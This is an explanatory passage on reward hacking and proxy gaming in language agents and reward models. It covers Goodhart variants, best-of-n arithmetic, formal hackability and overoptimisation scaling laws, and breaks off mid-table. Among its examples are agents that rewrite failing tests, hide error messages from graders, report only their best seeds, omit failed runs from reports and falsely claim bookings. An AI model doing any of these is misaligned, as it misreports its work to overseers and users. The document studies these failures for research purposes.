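# Proxy gaming in the training and refinement of language agents, and the case for withholding the answer key

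## What are a proxy score, an answer key and a refinement loop?

A language agent is a language model that acts in several steps with tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or a folder of files. Developers improve these agents by raising a proxy score, such as the share of tests an agent passes or questions it answers correctly. The score stands in for the quality people want, which is usually harder to measure, and a higher score does not always mean a better agent. Reward hacking means raising the score without the improvement it should reflect.

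The answer key, which researchers also call gold, is the set of reference answers, labels or hidden tests that an evaluator grades against. One proposed remedy for proxy gaming is gold-free refinement, in which the process that improves the agent never reads the key, although an outside evaluator may still grade with it.

### Agents, and two ways to improve them

An agent can act on its surroundings, whereas a chatbot only replies to messages. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, use SWE-bench as their programming example. SWE-bench is a collection of real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code and has to write a patch, then automated tests check whether the patch works. In the original experiments, the model wrote its patch in one go, and the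 best model solved 1.96% of the problems. Later systems gave the model a terminal so that it could search the code and edit files as it went.

The prompts, tools, memory and code around a model make up its harness. The AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the harness together. So developers can work on either.

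Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, each attempt earns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. Refinement changes the answer itself, or the agent's prompt, notes or code, without changing the weights. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "model optimization" and "inference refinement".

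A refinement loop is a repeated cycle of attempt, feedback and revision. The refiner reads the feedback and proposes changes, and may be the agent itself or a separate model. Much of the loop's appeal is its efficiency. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) compared a loop that rewrites prompts with a standard reinforcement learning method on six tasks. The prompt loop did 6% better on average and needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts (runs of the agent, including scoring). The prompt loop also works on models whose weights the developer cannot change.

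### Reflexion: an agent that writes itself lessons

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the early loops of this kind. An actor, a language model with some tools, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a language model reads the record of the attempt and the score, then writes a short note on what went wrong. The note goes into a memory, which usually holds one to three notes. The actor reads the memory before it tries again, and no weights change during the process.

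One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, found a mug on desk 1, carried it to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. Afterwards it wrote a note that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp.

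Over repeated attempts, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 such tasks, while an agent that simply retried stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial. That is a large gain, but some of what the Reflexion agent learned applied only to the task it was retrying. A count of tasks solved on retry does not distinguish lessons that might help in another room, such as "Look for the lamp first", from those that will not, such as "The lamp is on desk 1".

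The loop also depends heavily on its evaluator. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method, in which the agent writes tests for its own code and reflects on the failures, solved 68%. With reflection but no tests, the agent solved only 52%, because it could no longer tell when a program was already right and kept editing until it broke it. For trivia-style questions, the evaluator compared each answer with the reference answer between attempts. Developers still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a household agent that uses the same loop and stores up to three lessons.

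### What the evaluator can observe

The notation in *GEPA* is a convenient way to separate the score from the key. Each task is a pair (x, m). The agent gets x, the question or problem. The evaluator also holds m, which may contain a gold answer, a grading rubric or a set of unit tests. The agent produces an output y, and a metric μ compares y with m and returns a number between 0 and 1. Over n tasks the proxy score is the average:

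score = (1/n) × [μ(y₁, m₁) + … + μ(yₙ, mₙ)]

Developers want to maximise the expected value of μ over every task the agent might meet, and ultimately the real quality that μ approximates. But the n tasks may not be typical of the rest, and μ may measure quality inaccurately even on those n.

How inaccurate μ is depends on the kind of evaluator. For code, developers mostly use unit tests, short programs that run a piece of the agent's code on a chosen input and check the result. These tests are fast and repeatable and need little compute, but they only cover the inputs someone thought to include. When Reflexion agents wrote their own tests for HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong. On MBPP, a similar set, the share was 16.3%, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 scored without it.

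Exact match compares the agent's answer with the reference answer as text, so it rejects correct answers written in a different form. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. The same model scored 95% with the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness.

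A rubric is a list of criteria, such as whether a support agent explained a refund clearly. It suits open-ended work, but good work that falls outside the list gets no credit. A judge model, which is a language model used as an evaluator, often applies the rubric. Judge models can handle free-form answers, but their verdicts vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises developers to check them closely against human experts. Models are particularly weak at judging their own work. In a separate engineering post on harness design, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their output even when a person would find it plainly mediocre.

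Developers still check automatic graders against human judgment, even though human graders are slow and expensive and disagree with one another. Anthropic's test for a good task is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which is a hard test to meet for something like a research report.

The evidence the evaluator gets also matters. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked" when the database contains no reservation. A judge with only the transcript could easily pass that agent. A database check would catch the missing reservation, but it would miss an agent that booked the flight and insulted the customer.

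Scoring errors can also penalize the agent. Opus 4.5 was scored as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that, in Anthropic's view, gave the customer a better result. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that some of its tasks told agents to reach a certain score while the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

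Even a sound pass count doesn't show why it changed. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* lists some possible causes of a drop: the model was overconfident about an ambiguous prompt, skipped the tests before submitting, or made up a command-line option. A refiner that gets only the total has to guess the cause.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was working at the Bank of England when he proposed it. In the early 1970s economists had estimated how much money people would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. These estimates failed in most developed countries in 1972–74, and Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the estimate for the central bank's own preferred measure of money almost always failed worst. This led him to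 write, in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, that a statistical regularity will collapse when a government relies on it for control. The paper, which Goodhart (1984) republished as *Problems of Monetary Management*, was about Britain's unhappy experience with a new monetary system after 1971. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording about measures and targets.

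Britain provided another example when the Thatcher government made £M3, a broad measure of money, the centrepiece of its financial strategy. The Bank had warned that the link between £M3 and national income was unreliable. In June 1980, £M3 jumped by nearly 5% in one month, after the Bank had forecast a little over 2%. It kept growing fast for several years, but no similar surge in incomes followed.

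The analogy with language agents is useful but imperfect. Banks and borrowers react to a policy by looking for ways around it. A refinement loop can produce similar gaming even if nobody in it has that motive, because it keeps whichever version scores higher.

### Training, validation and test sets

Machine learning researchers have long split their data to guard against misleading scores. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the basic rule: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." Many projects add a validation set for choosing among versions during development.

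A holdout is a set of tasks or tests that the refiner can't see and that is used only for measurement. The test set is a holdout as long as nobody uses its results to make further changes. A validation set is only partly a holdout, because its scores are used to choose which version to keep, even though the refiner doesn't see its questions.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, give a good idea of how much this matters for prompts. They ran a refinement loop with nine different rules for what the refiner gets to read, on five datasets, typically with 100 training, 150 validation and 150 test questions. (They call the validation set "calibration".) Each run lasted 20 rounds. The averages over the nine rules were:

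| Dataset | Change on validation set (points) | Change on test set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math (competition maths) | +12.7 | +15.4 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | +1.8 | +4.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +4.9 | −1.7 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several texts) | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | +10.7 | +2.9 |
| Mean of the five | +6.5 | +4.5 |

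On GPQA, a developer who saw only the validation score would have concluded that the prompts were improving, although they did slightly worse on fresh questions. On the maths sets, the validation score erred in the opposite direction. Zhou and Cheng therefore warn against treating the gap between the two scores as a direct measure of overfitting, because it also reflects chance and differences in difficulty between the sets.

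### An example: 100 questions about contracts

Suppose a company wants an agent to review its contracts. It collects 100 questions, such as "Can the supplier raise its prices in the first year?", and its lawyers write the answer key. The agent searches the contract to answer each question. An evaluator compares the 100 answers with the key and reports how many are right. A refiner, here a second language model, reads the feedback and rewrites the agent's instructions. The agent answers the same 100 questions again, and the new instructions stay if the score rises.

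Say the agent starts at 61. The refiner adds an instruction to check the amendments as well as the main text, and the score rises to 68, so the company keeps the instruction. The next rewrite scores 66, so the company discards it.

Real systems are similar. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) prints its instructions to the refiner, which are to evaluate the current prompt once, read the report, and then either patch the prompt or stop. Agrawal and colleagues add safeguards. Their loop tries each new prompt on a small batch and moves it on to a separate validation set only if it beats its predecessor. The validation results determine the final choice of prompt.

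The contract loop can go wrong because of the measure it uses, because the refiner has access to the answer key, or because it reuses the same questions.

If the evaluator checks only a final yes or no, the agent can be right for bad reasons. For example, if 70 of the 100 correct answers are "no", an instruction to say "no" whenever the contract is unclear may well raise the score, even though the company's lawyers would not consider the contract review any better.

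Access to the answer key is a more direct problem. If the feedback includes the correct answers, the refiner can copy them into the instructions, such as "for the warehouse lease, the notice period is 90 days". This raises the score without making the agent better at handling other leases. *HERO* (2026), a system that refines prompts for writing programs, guards against this by telling its refiner to propose reusable rules and then filtering out any candidate prompt that copies reference answers.

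Reusing the same questions inflates the score even when the refiner never reads the key and the measure is sound. Suppose the agent's true success rate on such questions is 60%, and no rewrite changes it. On 100 questions, luck alone typically moves the score up or down by about 5 points. If these variations are independent, the best of twenty useless rewrites will score around 69%, and the loop will keep it. Statisticians faced the same problem well before language agents, when analysts repeatedly consulted one holdout and used each result to choose their next step. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes one solution, in which analysts can access the holdout only through a differentially private algorithm, which limits how much any single record can affect the result.

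## Why can a score rise when capability does not?

In the contract example, luck alone made the best of twenty useless rewrites look like an improvement. Asking more questions would reduce that kind of error, but it would not help with a score that measures the wrong thing.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators as a kind of lossy compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities, such as truthfulness, safety and tone, to a single number, so very different outputs can get the same score. If it checks only the final line of a proof, a valid proof and a fabricated one get equal marks, and the fabricated one is usually easier to produce.

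### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures by cause. It describes a regulator who wants some goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so keeps whatever scores high on M. Here the regulator is the developer or the refinement loop, and M is the proxy score.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score also favours lucky errors. Training a model involves random choices determined by a number called the seed, so results vary from seed to seed. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes research agents that privately ran a method with many seeds and shared only the best result, which raised the reported score without improving the method.

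Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system into a region where the usual relationship between M and G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limits. A coding example, also used in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), is test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. Ordinary levels of coverage are a fair sign of careful testing, but an agent that maximises coverage can write tests that run every line and check nothing. The paper classes "make it fast" as regressional, because speed correlates with good engineering until the agent pursues it so far that nobody can maintain the code. That looks more like an extremal case, since the relationship itself changes and measuring more carefully would not restore it.

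Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a metric that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Code with many unit tests tends to be more reliable because careful developers produce both. An agent that adds tests on request raises their number without adding the care that makes code reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant also count direct manipulation of the metric as causal Goodhart, as when a teacher changes the grades. An agent that rewrites a failing test until it passes does the same, which is called evaluator tampering.

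Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts how the authorities in French-colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. An agent behaves like the rat catchers when it expects a judge model to read its report and leaves out its failed runs. To do this, the agent must know something about its evaluator and have a reason to want a high score.

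Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, which makes them easy to calculate.

### Choosing the best of 100 noisy scores

Suppose a refiner writes 100 versions of a prompt. Their true quality G follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator adds an independent error E with the same distribution:

M = G + E

The loop keeps the version with the highest M. Its expected true quality follows in four steps.

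1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so M has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41.
2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest score averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55.
3. Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of any score is quality: E[G | M] = M/2.
4. The winner's true quality therefore averages 3.55/2 ≈ 1.77.

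Selecting on true quality directly would give 2.51. The noisy search still captures 71% of that gain, which is well worth having, but the winning score is twice the winner's real quality. The same steps work for other numbers of candidates:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality if the loop could select on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
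| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

More search always both helps here and widens the gap between score and quality. Akhbari calls this gap from selection the "overfitting tax". In a loop that runs for many generations, the tax depends on the total number of attempts scored, so splitting the same budget into more rounds need not reduce it.

The size of the loss depends on the noise. With normally distributed errors, the winner's expected quality is the ideal figure multiplied by the correlation between score and quality, which is 0.71 in this example. If the evaluator's errors are twice as large, the correlation drops to 0.45, and the winner's score averages 5.61 while its quality averages only 1.12. With the original errors, scoring every candidate four times and averaging the scores halves the error, provided the four errors are independent, and raises the winner's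 expected quality to 2.24.

Sources disagree about how serious this mechanism is. Manheim and Garrabrant write that it "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it perhaps the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because Bayes' rule can correct the winner's score without improving the choice of winner. Someone who knows the size of the noise can halve the winning score and get an unbiased estimate of 1.77. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the loop picks the same candidate and still falls short of 2.51. The correction can change the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, for instance when one prompt was tested on 10 questions and another on 1,000.

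*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* argues that optimising a measure, however weakly, makes us more likely to miss the real target. That seems too strong. If the aim is a better prompt, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is much better than one picked at random.

Stricter selection by score can also keep improving quality when the two are only weakly correlated among the top candidates. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all candidates, but only about 0.30 within the top 1% by score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that with normal distributions this correlation shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter. In what the paper calls the benign case, expected quality still rises without limit as long as quality varies more than the error does. If the errors are independent, even that condition is unnecessary.

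The comforting result depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Some errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the intuition that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, it is likely because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large. Suppose an evaluator scores a program by its speed-up, the old running time divided by the new one. A timing bug that records almost no running time could give a speed-up in the thousands. With enough attempts, the top score will probably come from that bug and be a very poor measure of the program's speed.

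El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error distribution determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful. In a heavy-tailed example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to accompany poor quality, and the expected quality of the selected candidates falls towards its minimum as the score rises.

### A rare output with the highest score

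Pass rates and most rubric scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. A rare output at the very top of the range can do similar damage. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a model has three possible outputs for one prompt:

| Output | Chance per attempt | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
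| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, which C has a lot of. For a coding agent, A might be a sound patch, B a partial patch, and C a patch that hides error messages from a grader that counts them.

Gans uses the example to study training. A single attempt has an average quality of 0.743, but as the pressure to maximise the proxy increases, the model eventually produces only C, and quality falls to 0.4. Something similar happens with the same three outputs under best-of-n selection, in which the model makes n independent attempts and the loop keeps the one with the highest score.

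C has the highest score, so it wins whenever it turns up at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. B wins only if every attempt produces B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. A wins the rest of the time, with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. Weighting each output's quality by its chance of winning gives

true quality = 0.4 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) + 0.9 × (0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 × 0.49ⁿ
= 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

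and the same calculation with the proxy scores gives

proxy score = 0.64 − 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.14 × 0.49ⁿ

With four attempts, 0.98⁴ is 0.922 and 0.49⁴ is 0.058, so true quality is 0.4 + 0.461 − 0.017 = 0.84.

| Attempts (n) | Chance that C wins | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
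| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The first few attempts mostly replace B with A, which is a real improvement. After that, hardly any B is left to replace, and further attempts mainly give C more chances to appear. From 4 attempts to 100, the score rises by about 0.02 while quality drops by almost 0.4.

A developer who checked this proxy beforehand would probably have been satisfied with it. Over single attempts, its correlation with true quality is 0.88, higher than the 0.71 in the noisy example, where search never did any harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a positive correlation in a reference sample does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target, though this does not mean every proxy turns harmful. The outcome depends on how the proxy behaves among the highest scores, and an ordinary sample contains few of those.

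Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-n selection, with some technical conditions, expected true quality changes direction at most once as n increases. It can keep rising, keep falling, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, as it does in the table. They call the peak of this last pattern the hacking threshold. In the three-output example, the peak comes where the two changing terms balance, at 2ⁿ ≈ 21, or n ≈ 4.4, and the best whole number is 4.

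Their method for finding the threshold needs a sample of outputs with true quality scores. The threshold would not be visible from the proxy score alone, because that score keeps rising smoothly after true quality peaks.

### The formal definition of a hackable proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy could make behaviour worse. A policy, π, is a rule for how the agent acts in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average. The true reward and the proxy are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

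J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a pair, π and π′, where switching from π to π′ raises the score but lowers the quality. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Their first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less (1 against 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It gives some sets of rooms the same score even though their worth differs, but it never scores a set above one that is worth more.

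That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. It averages 0.9 on the proxy, and its work is worth an average of 1.9. If it cleans only the attic, every day, its proxy score rises to 1.0 while the value of its work falls to 1.0.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Their main theorem applies to any set of policies containing at least one policy whose action probabilities could all shift slightly, in any combination, without taking it out of the set. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is the same for all policies.

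The reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. For each reward function, total reward therefore increases fastest in one direction in the space of visit counts. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, and policies can vary freely, some small change to the policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

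The problem remains even if we consider only policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, because the policies in each set can still vary.

If the set of policies is finite, however, and they do not all behave identically, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor an exact copy of the true reward's ranking. A loop that chooses among twenty fixed prompts is closer to this case, while training, which adjusts probabilities continuously, is closer to the main theorem. But the finite result guarantees only that such a proxy exists. The developer still has to find it, and the project's existing tests may well not be it.

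The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They don't account for how likely the agent is to move from π to π′ or how much quality it would lose. A proxy therefore counts as hackable even if the only such pair of policies would never arise in practice, or if the two differ only slightly in quality. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

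### Why a hackable proxy can still be useful

By this definition the three-output proxy is hackable from the start, because always producing C scores higher than always producing A but gives much worse work. Yet a loop that makes four attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one gets better work than a single attempt does, because it usually finds A and rarely finds C.

More generally, if each attempt has probability p of finding an exploit, n independent attempts will find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly n × p when n × p is small. With a one-in-a-million exploit, 100 attempts have about a one-in-10,000 chance of finding it. Ordinary improvements are far more common, so a short search mostly finds those. The noisy example is milder still, because although the worse prompt scores higher in many pairs, those pairs never outweigh the good choices on average, however long the search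 runs.

The definition also counts some harmless pairs of behaviours. It treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically, so excellent behaviour with a low score also makes a proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple good behaviour with a low score is more of a concern, because an agent might find it early in training, which would make the proxy look trustworthy, and then abandon it as the score climbs.

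*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises the case for moderation under the name Goldilocks' Law. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But however little information the designer can convey, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This too is an existence result, so it does not show that any particular benchmark is such a proxy.

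Developers cannot assume that weak optimisation will stay weak. The 2% figure for C describes one model at one time. A more capable model might discover on its first attempt that hiding error messages raises the score. A refinement loop can have the same effect without a better model, because it keeps the highest-scoring candidates. Once C appears and gets the top score, the next round starts from C. The simple formula assumes independent attempts, so it would understate the risk in such a loop. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot that suddenly discovered a cartwheeling gait, which so far exceeded the previous best results that it broke the simulator.

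### Real gain, overstated gain and loss of quality

A developer who sees only a rising score could be looking at any of three outcomes:

| Outcome | True quality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real gain | Rises in line with the score | Going from 1 attempt to 4 with the three outputs: quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Overstated gain | Rises less than the score implies, or not at all | The best of 100 noisy prompts: the score is 3.55 and quality is 1.77 |
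| Gain with loss of quality | Falls | Going from 4 attempts to 100 with the three outputs: quality falls from 0.84 to 0.47 |

The twenty useless contract rewrites are an extreme case of overstated gain, with nine extra points on the score and no change in quality.

Comparing the two changes takes some care, because a score and the quality behind it rarely share a scale. In the three-output example quality at first rises faster than the proxy does. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which deals with legal reasoning models, handles this with a measure it calls the regret gap:

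regret gap = rise in proxy score − α × rise in true quality

The constant α converts quality into proxy units. It is estimated from an early phase of the run, when proxy and quality are assumed to still move together. For the three outputs, the first four values of n give an α of about 0.6, which makes the regret gap about 0.03 at 10 attempts and 0.25 at 100. The same work tracks the correlation between proxy and quality over time. The correlation is a good way to spot a reversal but is less useful for detecting overstatement, because two quantities can be perfectly correlated while one rises half as fast as the other.

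Whether quality has fallen also depends on the point of comparison. At 10 attempts the three-output loop does worse than at 4 but better than at 1. Khalaf and colleagues would say that hacking has begun, since quality is past its peak. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares the optimised policy with a base policy, usually the agent before optimisation. It defines reward hacking as occurring when the proxy correlates with true reward under the base policy, but the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. By that definition, hacking starts at 19 attempts, where quality first drops below the original 0.743. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Comparison with the base policy is probably more useful to a developer deciding whether to replace an existing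 agent, while the peak matters more to someone deciding when to stop the search.

Scoring the winner again on fresh tasks with the same grader distinguishes some of these cases. In the noisy example, the new error is zero on average, so the winner's score drops from 3.55 to about 1.77, revealing the overstatement. But if the grader still counts error messages and the patch still hides them, output C will score 0.64 again, and only a different measure of quality will expose the problem.

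## What happens when a proxy trains the model?

In the three-output example, output C had a 2% chance on every attempt, however many attempts the loop made. Reinforcement learning changes that chance. If C scores highest, each round of training makes it a little more likely, and after enough rounds the model may produce it on the first try.

### How a score changes the weights

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a large training run for language agents. At each step the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, about 25,000 attempts in all. Roughly two thirds of the tasks involve programming. Graders score every attempt, and the algorithm then works out its advantage:

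advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 attempts at the same task

The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the text and actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The next step starts from the adjusted model.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts to repair a program pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If one of the four passed by copying a published repair, its advantage is also +0.75, so training reinforces copying as strongly as it does a genuine repair.

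The result is also harder to inspect than a rewritten prompt. If a refiner tells the contract agent to say "no" whenever a clause is unclear, a lawyer can read that instruction and delete it. Training stores the same habit in billions of numbers that the model also uses for every other task.

Training on a proxy can still work. During Xiaomi's run, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, at a cost of $2.6 million. In a related experiment, the average success rate in three harnesses that Xiaomi kept out of training rose from about 50% to 66%. Tricks that worked only in the training harnesses would not produce that gain.

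### Reward-model overoptimisation

Many tasks have no tests to run, and asking people to judge thousands of answers at every training step would be too expensive. Chatbot developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its score as the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimize answers for such a proxy before they get worse.

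Even this measurement would have needed many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. A fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and tracked the gold score without using it in the optimisation.

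To express how far optimisation had moved a model, they used KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same answers:

KL = average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y from the optimised model

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y under the optimised model and π₀(y) its probability under the original. KL is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9. With d as the square root of KL, and with the gold score set to zero at the start, two simple curves fitted the results:

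best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The gold score rises faster at first when α is larger and starts to fall sooner when β is larger. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, and the score returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

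For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or about 150 attempts, with a gold score of 1. At 60,000 attempts, the gold score falls to 0.66. In the experiments, the proxy score kept climbing, eventually roughly in proportion to d.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 attempts. They ran the experiment with up to 60,000 attempts only afterwards, and the curve still predicted the gold score well.

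Larger reward models delayed the damage, and β fell smoothly as their size increased. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not improve it.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had only the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

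Random error alone can't explain the downturn. In the noisy example with 100 prompts, true quality kept rising with the score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length has stopped helping.

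The gold score in this study is itself a proxy, because it comes from a model trained to predict human preferences. That model has the same basic architecture as the proxies. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The experiment would also miss errors that the proxy and the gold model share. If both overrate confident answers, their scores rise together, and quality as people judge it may well peak before the gold score does.

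Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for gold. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect.

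The experiments also used models from the GPT-3 family, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could do so.

### Training on the look of legal reasoning

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words. Unlike a reward model, which learns from judgments about quality, this reward deliberately left quality out. The instructions told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward didn't depend on whether the model complied.

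On 84 held-out cases, 54.2% of the answers the model gave before training were right. After training it answered only 5 of the 84, and got one right. The decline started early. At step 15 of 476, accuracy over all 84 cases was 50%, and by step 45 it was 33%. Sahoo and Shenk also tested the model on a larger set of 320 questions:

| Measure (320 questions) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
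| Questions answered | 90.0% | 10.9% |
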